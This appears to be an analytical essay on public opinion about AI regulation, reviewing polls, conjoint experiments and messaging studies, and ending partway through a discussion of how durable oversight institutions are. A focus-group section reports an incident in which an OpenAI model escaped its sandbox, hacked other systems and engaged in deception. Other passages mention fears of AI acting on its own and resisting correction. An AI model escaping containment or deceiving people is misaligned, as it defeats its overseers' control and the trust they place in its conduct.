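A respondent who answers one question at a time can approve of safety, innovation, government control and private initiative all at once. A conjoint experiment instead makes people choose between pairs of imaginary proposals, which researchers build by combining features at random. Because the combinations are random, the researchers can measure how much each feature adds to a proposal's popularity.

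Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. For each of three fields (the workplace, policing and warfare), respondents read a short account of AI's benefits and risks and then made three choices.

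If a respondent prefers a national safety rule from the government to an international innovation rule from technology firms, that one choice doesn't show which feature mattered. But across about 128,000 choices, safety appears equally often with every combination of the other two features, so their effects cancel out.

People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The gaps between government and firms, and between international and national rules, were only about 3 points each. The 12 points understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same objective in about 43% of the pairs, so the objective could not affect the choice and each proposal won half the time on average. If safety proposals won 56% overall, they must have won about 61% of the pairs in which only one proposal put safety first (0.43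 × 50 + 0.57 × 61 ≈ 56). That is a clear preference, but innovation proposals still won about four in ten of those pairs.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Who should develop the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
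| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

Support for regulation in general was high in all seven countries. It was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and among those who knew more about it, which fits the theory that belief in AI's power leads to support for oversight. But the knowledge test had only three questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, so a person could get them all right and still think language models are useless.

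Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to support, although American polls show a clear party gap. They measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and pooled the answers from seven countries, so the average could easily hide an American division. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found that politics did matter in a German telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023. Support for legal rules depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned AI law adequate, presumably because people who think a law too weak want legal rules.

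The conjoint experiment did not cover the testing or licensing of frontier models. The only downside it attached to safety was the loss of a proposal to promote innovation, and "people's safety against AI harms" is easy to favour.

### What each reason assumes about AI

People give many reasons for wanting rules, and most of them do not require a high opinion of what AI can do.

| Reason | What a person has to believe | Requires high capability belief? |
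|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI can do enough for employers to cut staff or pay | Partly |
| Electricity and data centres | Companies will build large data centres nearby | No |
| Children | Children use chatbots, and some of the answers harm them | No |
| Privacy | Companies collect personal data and use it in AI | No |
| Distrust of large companies | The companies put their own interests first | No |
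| Loss of control | AI systems can act on their own and resist correction | Yes |

Worry about jobs is the most widespread. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition and 60% for illegal immigration. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. His fear depends on a belief about what AI will soon be able to do. Fear of lower pay doesn't require such a belief because, as Blix and Glimmer argue, employers can use even a mediocre system as a threat.

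People can worry about electricity bills without having any opinion of AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% for job losses. Navigator asked people to pick their two main concerns and got a different order, with 44% choosing safety and security and 35% each choosing the economy and society. But its safety item combined scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so it counted people worried about scam calls together with people who fear extinction.

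*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI harms privacy and 13% thought it helps. There is less evidence on children. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants strict rules, concludes from a collection of polls that voters in both parties reject attempts to stop states from regulating AI, especially to protect children online.

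Distrust of AI companies is nearly as common as worry about jobs. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the USC survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. Many people who want government rules may therefore distrust the government too, but less than they distrust the companies.

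Loss of control is the only worry that clearly requires believing AI is highly capable, and a majority share it too. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters feared that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, however, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People can also want human control because they think AI is unreliable. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters opposed letting the government use AI to choose targets for military strikes, a sensible position for anyone who thinks AI would choose the wrong targets.

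### Regulating something you think is a con

Someone who believes that AI companies are selling a fraud has a reason to want rules. Drug regulators reject both harmful medicines and ineffective ones, and rejecting the ineffective ones protects patients from wasting money and missing proper treatment. A person with a low opinion of AI might want the same protection for patients whose hospital buys a useless diagnostic program.

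September's polls suggest that many people who dismiss warnings about AI as marketing still support rules. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings about the end of humanity were a marketing stunt. In the same month, only 9% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Even if all of those opponents thought the warnings were a stunt, about two-thirds of the people who thought so did not oppose the standards. This estimate is approximate because it combines two separate samples.

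Quinnipiac's own figures give a firmer estimate of support among people who do not fear extinction. Overall, 86% supported the standards, and 25% were not concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even if everyone else supported the standards, they would account for only 75 points, so at least 11 points must have come from the unconcerned, or 44% of that group. If 95% of everyone else supported the standards, the share among the unconcerned would be 59%.

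People who doubt AI's capabilities may still want different rules from people who don't. A law against false advertising punishes companies whose products do less than promised, while a test for dangerous abilities matters only if the product may do more than the public realises. Someone who is sure that models cannot help anyone build a weapon could see that test as a waste of money, or even as free publicity for the company.

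### Rules for the products people can see

Disbelief could therefore lead lawmakers to regulate chatbots, hiring software and data centres but leave frontier models alone. People certainly want the first kind of rule. In the USC survey, 78% thought the government did too little about data centres, slightly more than the 76% who thought so about AI. A politician who wants credit from voters could act on data centres and do nothing about frontier models.

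There is little direct evidence that doubters cause this. No published poll appears to compare which laws people would choose depending on how capable they think AI is. The nearest result is Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people who saw more risk in AI preferred safety to innovation more strongly, but that concerns AI's danger, not its ability. The public tends to approve of rules for frontier AI when pollsters describe them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards for advanced AI to a deregulatory approach, though the institute campaigns on the subject and wrote the questions. New York's AI safety law also shows that legislators can regulate the most advanced models while the public is still worried about electricity bills.

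Disbelief among officials may matter more for oversight than disbelief among voters. Voters rarely specify which systems a law should cover, but a legislator who thinks frontier models are harmless can leave them out of the bill.

### Why AI stays low on voters' lists

The share of voters who name AI as a priority rises with the number of issues they may name. In the polls already described, about 1% of voters made AI their single top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 6% put it among their top two (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October, 21% of Navigator's respondents put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Most voters call AI regulation urgent when they don't have to weigh it against other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*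 (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% of voters considered government action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent.

Few people seem to vote even on a danger they consider likely, so disbelief may not explain AI's low ranking among voters' issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so, roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of other voters. Rounding makes the 7% and 5% uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to people's priorities.

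Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about advanced AI, has said that the danger is not most Americans' main concern and should not be.

Salience can still rise quickly. The share of Navigator's respondents who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, about the same as for crime and taxes but well below inflation, at 61%. The rise coincided with warnings about rogue AI agents, company leaders' calls for a slowdown and a campaign full of advertisements about data centres, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from people changing their minds about AI's abilities.

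### The price of falling behind China

Supporters of light regulation often argue that strict American rules would let China take the lead. Polls that mention this drawback, or a smaller one, give very different results.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the Fox News version of the question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises Politico's September poll, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

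| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% for, 9% against |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
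| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk, and potentially falling behind | Split |

Fox News's careful option did not mention losing to China, so people could choose it without accepting that risk. Change Research did mention the risk, and most voters still accepted it, including more Republicans than rejected it. The Politico result looks worse for oversight, partly because respondents were asked about slowing development, which is a definite sacrifice, whereas stricter rules may not slow a company down. The evidence suggests that mentioning China reduces support for rules less than it reduces support for slowing development.

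Support for a pause also shrinks when polls offer more alternatives. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about a pause separately from other approaches, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate one until companies prove that advanced AI is safe. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause development. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until experts could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

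The Politico figures show that belief in the danger does not guarantee willingness to act on it. Of the adults polled, 63% saw a real possibility of destruction and only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw the possibility but did not want a pause, or about a quarter of those who saw it. Harris voters were 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk and 14 points more likely to want a pause, so the two groups disagree somewhat more about the remedy than about the danger.

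Disbelief may even make it easier to accept China getting ahead. A person who thinks AI is useless loses nothing if China builds more of it. Someone who thinks AI will decide wars and dominate economies has the strongest reason both to regulate it and to want America to have it first. That may be why so many people who work in AI supported unrestricted development in the institute's survey. No poll appears to break down answers to the China question by what people think AI can do, so the claim that doubters are the first to drop their support for regulation remains a guess.

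Mistaken beliefs about which country leads in AI could affect support for oversight more than mistaken beliefs about what AI can do. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although American companies build the strongest models. People who used chatbots were just as likely as non-users to put China ahead. Someone who thinks the country is already behind may feel that it can't risk slowing down.

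How much Americans care about leading in AI is also disputed. The research organisation RAND concluded in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* that the public seems to regard winning the race as a top national priority. In Pew's survey, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults considered competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said this about keeping AI under human control.

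### Shallow majorities and cancelled data centres

A sceptic could accept all these polls and still doubt that they matter. People answer in seconds and give up nothing by agreeing, and some statements are so easy to agree with that nearly everyone does. In one poll in Public Citizen's collection, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. By early December, after the October poll, Congress had still passed no law to regulate AI. The administration had instead announced that several leading developers would follow voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, with no stated consequences for breaking them.

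The campaign against data centres shows that public opposition can change what gets built. In early 2026 developers cancelled a record number of projects amid local resistance, according to data cited by Axios, and Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback a "binding constraint" on construction. Some of those projects may have failed for other reasons, such as cost or a shortage of power. The local ballot measures in November are firmer evidence, because opponents of development won nearly all of them and the results decided policy directly.

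Opponents of data centres had a local official who could refuse a permit, a known site and a cost that neighbours expected to see on their bills. They also did not need to agree about AI, since a resident who thinks chatbots are a fad can sign the same petition as one who fears superintelligence. Larger majorities do not explain their success. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported limits on data centres, while 80% and 61% supported stricter AI rules.

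Frontier oversight has none of these advantages. The people a dangerous model might harm do not live near the company that trains it, and no county board votes on whether to release it. Blocking data centres limits the computing power available for training, but a developer who loses one site can look for another. It also doesn't reveal whether a model can hack into a bank. A state could approve a large data centre only if its owner submits the models trained there to independent tests. Residents who care mainly about their electricity bills would then help create a rule for frontier AI, although a company could avoid it by training its models in another state.

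## Which messages and experiences change minds

Advocates of frontier oversight can try to change what people believe about AI, or they can tie their proposed rules to worries people already have, as opponents of data centres did with electricity bills. Researchers have tested both approaches, usually by randomly assigning people to read different texts and comparing their answers. Reading about AI's dangers generally makes people think worse of AI but has a smaller effect on which laws they want. Hardly anyone has checked whether either change lasts.

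### Fear, hope and faith in the remedy

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. One version focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them.

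The fearful article raised people's sense of the danger most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is under four percentage points. The article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low", so it raised concern among some people who would otherwise have dismissed the danger outright.

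All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it most, although the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Support was higher among readers who found their article credible and thought regulation would work. The fearful article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Roniger also found that Republicans saw more risk than other people but were less willing to regulate, so making people more afraid of AI may not make them want regulation.

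The study used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could have caused the differences. Roniger admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, a programme close to the AI safety movement, funded the study.

A later experiment suggests why hope may matter. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had also become more afraid of losing control of AI. The experiment compared these readers' answers before and after reading, without a control group, and included them mainly to check that a single session could change opinions at all. In the main experiment,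 another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, and it made little difference whether the articles described AI in human terms, such as saying it "thinks".

The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for advocates, because testing is the mildest form of oversight they propose. Participants were asked how far tests can prevent harm, and someone who has just learned how unpredictable AI can be may reasonably answer "not very far". But someone who concludes that tests are useless has little reason to support a law that requires them. Roniger's results suggest that a warning should also explain how the proposed rule would reduce the danger.

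### Large changes in belief, small changes in policy

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) measured beliefs and policy views in the same experiment. The 2,142 participants, all American adults, received a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its energy use, or nothing. They then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by about 21 points and the negative text lowered it by about 29.

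The researchers also asked how likely people were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, again on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points, less than a fifth of its effect on beliefs. That is equivalent to one reader in 37 switching from complete opposition to complete support. Support was already fairly high in the control group (42), which left less room for it to grow.

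The negative text, which was only about energy, also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by more than 10 points. Bad news about one aspect of AI can therefore change opinions of the whole technology, as the affect heuristic predicts. The experiment covered only environmental rules, so it does not show that people would want every kind of AI regulated.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out nearer harms?

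Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. In each, one group read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, with a short introduction to each story. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

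The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, uncertain amount in the third.

One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the change was small, statistically uncertain and in the opposite direction. Any distraction effect is therefore probably small or absent, at least right after people read a few headlines.

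*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the finding as support for its view that concerns about AI tend to reinforce one another. That is plausible for individuals, who can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding or regulators' attention, which are scarcer than worry. A legislature with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose between deepfakes and frontier models, even if its voters worry about both.

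### Jobs and children, or catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues think advocates should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction, although they believe the danger is real. They recommend talking instead about harms people can picture in their own lives, especially harms to jobs and children. They point out that web search data showed very little interest in "AI extinction", even after hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a public warning in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

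A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Based on these choices, messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

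This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changed minds, because there was no control group. A message that ranks last may still persuade. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, though their ranking fits the polls in which far more people worry about jobs than about extinction. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

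Telling people that AI will soon threaten jobs doesn't seem to make them more worried. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment on 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told some participants that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, and others that it would do so by 2030 or 2060. Participants given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. Menon calls Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Participants may also have doubted the forecast, since a date with no evidence behind it gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind.

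The main objection to the concrete approach is that people who support protecting jobs or privacy may not support testing frontier models. Someone who joins a campaign to save jobs may be satisfied with retraining schemes or a tax on robots. They might even oppose a halt to frontier training if it threatened jobs in construction or technology.

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Randomly chosen groups read a fictitious political speech that was optimistic about AI and automation, pessimistic about them, or balanced. The table shows how each speech changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with a control group in which 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

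| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Uses pro-market arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | +8.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | +2.9 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | Not reported |

The pessimistic speech raised the general demand for action, but all three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for particular policies. Support rose by similar amounts for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Drawing attention to AI's economic effects may therefore raise support for frontier oversight a little, while raising support for minimum wages and school spending about as much.

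Long arguments about extinction can persuade people who are willing to listen. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Nate Soares, who leads an organisation that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, spoke and took questions for about an hour. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if nobody restrained AI companies. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, none of whom lowered their estimate. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

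People who attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical, and this audience was already very worried. The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. The results suggest that the argument can persuade newcomers. Trippenbach and colleagues might accept that, but they doubt whether millions of people would sit through it.

### When a real incident replaced a warning

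In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious tested a way to combine the two approaches in focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises the research. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of the message. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposed rules.

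In the July round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warning about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software), hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that catastrophe, which had seemed like conjecture in July, had become plausible.

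This fits the research on trust, since an incident is harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's warning. It also fits the availability heuristic, because the incident gave people a memorable example. But these were focus groups, not a randomised trial. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by acknowledging that the risk sounded like science fiction, and news about AI may have affected participants in the meantime. The summary omits the funder and the number of participants.

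The July round bears more directly on the objection to concrete messages. Participants supported six proposed interventions, including testing by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People drawn in by concern about jobs may therefore accept frontier testing if asked about it specifically. But participants had just heard a script that favoured those rules, and agreeing in a focus group is much easier than putting pressure on a senator. Conservatives were also warmer towards specific measures than towards "more regulation", so how a rule is described may matter as much as the reason for it.

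### Using AI and watching it do your job

People who think AI is useless might change their minds if they used it, but they might not want more oversight as a result. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain in July 2023, all with ChatGPT accounts. A randomly chosen group of 504 used ChatGPT to improve an email, judge two opposing texts and answer questions about a difficult passage, while the others did the same tasks without it.

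People who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they were more supportive of government training for workers. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT users expected to benefit personally but worried for other people.

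The fall in support for limits is similar to the eight-point gap Annenberg found between non-users and heavy users in the United States, though the questions differ. Using AI may therefore explain some of that gap. ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023, and the participants were curious enough to have accounts already, although 23% said they never used them. A trial with today's models and people who have never tried a chatbot could have a different result.

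Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Anelli and others (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing their most frequent task at work. The videos changed support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, presumably increasing it, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Watching AI do their job may make people see it as a replacement, rather than as the helpful tool they see when it improves their emails.

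Seeing AI's abilities can therefore raise enthusiasm or concern, depending on what people see and who stands to gain. Neither experiment showed people the abilities that matter most for frontier oversight, such as finding security flaws. Such a demonstration could convince a sceptic that AI is powerful without also presenting it as a convenient assistant, but no published trial appears to have tried it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a trial registered in June, should at least test the economic part of this explanation. Bottan and Preuss planned to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, technology helping workers, or an unrelated topic, and then measure support for AI regulation. They have not posted results.

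### Who delivers the message

Brodeur and colleagues also attributed the same text to either a scientist or a journalist. The attribution affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's preference for a fridge with AI. The participants probably had no strong feelings about an unnamed scientist or journalist.

A messenger's politics may matter more, as the experiment with ChatGPT and economic views in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* suggests. In the Engagious groups, conservatives and liberals reacted differently to the same three executives. Citing expert agreement can help persuade people, but AI's supporters can use it too. In two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about a scientific consensus raised support for AI meant to do social good.

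### Kahan's two channels

Kahan's theory offers a way to make a warning acceptable to people whose group tends to reject it. He and his colleagues say that a message has two channels, one for information, such as how much the planet has warmed, and one for cultural meaning, which is what the information seems to imply about the listener's way of life. A hierarchical individualist who admires industry usually hears about global warming from people who want to restrict industry, so accepting the information can feel like conceding that his side was wrong.

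Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, tried to change what evidence about climate change meant to people without changing the evidence itself. They gave the same scientific evidence to 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, and told some of them that geoengineering, the deliberate use of technology to alter the climate, could supplement cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. Geoengineering relies on human ingenuity, which should appeal to people who admire industry.

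People who learned about geoengineering divided less along cultural lines than a control group did over whether the evidence of climate change was valid. They were also slightly more concerned about climate change, although a rival theory predicted that they would relax because technology might solve the problem.

The result resembles solution aversion, and both may partly reflect ordinary inference about the motives of whoever presents the evidence. Whatever the cause, the practical advice is to pair a warning with a remedy that the warning's likely opponents can respect.

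For conservatives, an equivalent for AI might be to describe model testing as a defence against foreign hackers, or to emphasise security tools that American engineers could build. Nobody appears to have tested this, and there may be little partisan division for it to reduce at present, because Republicans and Democrats see AI as about equally risky. The approach would be more useful for keeping a testing law from becoming partisan, as the HPV vaccine did, than for reversing an existing split. Advocates would need a message that did not put off the other side, since a law sold entirely as a weapon against China could lose support on the left.

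### Minutes after reading

Roniger, Hoes and Gilardi, Brodeur and colleagues, and Haslberger and colleagues all measured opinions in the same survey in which people read the message or used AI. Kestin and Soares asked their audience again the same evening. These results show that opinions can change, but not whether the change lasts until the following week.

Evidence from politics is discouraging. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of covert persuasion by AI changed political views very little. People in ordinary life are distracted and hear opposing messages, whereas survey participants are paid to read one message carefully. Opinions of AI may be easier to change than opinions of taxes or immigration because people have had less time to form them, but nobody has run an equally long trial on opinions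 of AI.

The samples are another weakness. Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific users spend much of their time online and probably know more about AI than average. The half of adults who never use chatbots are likely to be under-represented, and a campaign against disbelief would most need to reach them.

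People also say they will act more often than they do. Battiston and colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition on AI and automation, then gave them a link to a real one. About 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered stated willingness to sign by about three percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI political reduces mobilisation, which may explain why parties had avoided the subject. That explanation now fits the United States poorly, since candidates there campaigned heavily on data centres in 2026, but the gap between what people say they will do and what they do probably remains.

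### Informing people or steering them

A campaign manipulates people when its message bypasses their judgement instead of giving them good reasons for a belief. It can test 18 messages and use the most effective one without manipulating anybody, just as doctors look for wording that patients will understand.

ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, accuses the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research of using polling as propaganda. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) points out that the last slide of the firm's report on AI and the cost of living identifies the rhetoric that most effectively "increases support for Democrats". This purpose does not make the firm's figures false, but readers who take the report for a neutral account of public opinion would be misled about why the firm chose its questions.

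People seem to object to persuasion even when they know about it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the United States and Britain, compared outreach that informs with outreach that tries to persuade and found a penalty for persuasion. In Britain, the effect was stronger among left-leaning people. Advocates who appear to be trying to persuade their audience may therefore lose the trust they need for later warnings.

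Using fears about jobs and children to build support for frontier rules is honest if the campaign explains what the proposed law would do, but deceptive if parents sign a petition about chatbots and suicide that is really for a licensing law with no effect on the chatbots their children use. Engagious' script partly avoids this problem because it presents the catastrophic risks openly and then describes each rule. Its use of a real incident is informative only if the account includes the facts that make the incident less frightening, such as how much damage the model did.

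It is easier to tell whether a message informs people about AI's abilities than about its future dangers. If a demonstration convinces someone that models can find security flaws, tests can show that the new belief is more accurate than the old one. No such test exists for the Harvard audience, whose median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%, though they were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Soares may be right, but a speaker who moves people that far from most expert estimates should tell them so and let them hear the best opposing arguments.

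## Oversight that survives a change of government

Warnings and demonstrations may change minds for only a few weeks, but Congress can sometimes pass a law in that time. The law then has to work long after the worry fades, under presidents who may dislike it. The United States and Britain have each changed governments once since they began testing frontier models, so there is some early evidence about which arrangements last.

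### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, follows several American reforms for years after they passed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which both parties supported, cut tax rates and removed many special breaks. Congress soon began to put breaks back, because each one mattered a great deal to some industry and hardly anyone organised to defend a simple tax code. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted much better. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, so airlines had no office to lobby for the old system. They also spent heavily on new route networks that made sense only in an open market.

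Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a law changes later politics. Andrea Campbell found that Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn retired people into unusually active voters who defend it. Feedback can also lead to a law's repeal. In 1988 Congress added cover for catastrophic illness to Medicare, the health programme for older people, and charged better-off pensioners extra for it. They protested, and Congress repealed the new cover the next year.

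An oversight body's funding matters as much as its supporters. In 1995 a newly Republican Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised legislators on science for more than 20 years, without repealing the law that created it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, and this protected it from hostile Congresses for over a decade. But in 2025 its acting head told staff to stop most of their work, and Republicans in Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

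Companies also become less hostile to a rule once they have paid to comply with it. Suppose a testing law costs a company $20 million to prepare for and $5 million a year afterwards. Before the law passes, defeating it would save the company both amounts. Repealing it two years later would save only the annual $5 million, and might help a competitor that had never prepared.

Oversight of frontier AI starts with few natural defenders. Pensioners can see the benefit of a pension, but people don't usually know when a test has saved them from a cyberattack. The groups most likely to notice a benefit are the firms that do the testing and the AI companies that already test their models and want rivals to bear the same cost.

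### Orders, statutes and budgets

AI oversight is harder to undo when it is set by statute than by executive order. Suppose a party that opposes oversight holds the presidency, the House and the Senate half the time each, and that control of one has no bearing on control of the others. A president from that party can revoke an executive order alone, so an order is at risk half the time. Repealing a statute normally takes all three, which the party holds together 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the time.

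A budget, by contrast, needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president every year, so one opponent can hold it up. If each is as likely to be hostile as not, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is hostile is 7/8.

| What an opponent wants to do | Who has to be hostile | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke an executive order | The president | 1/2 |
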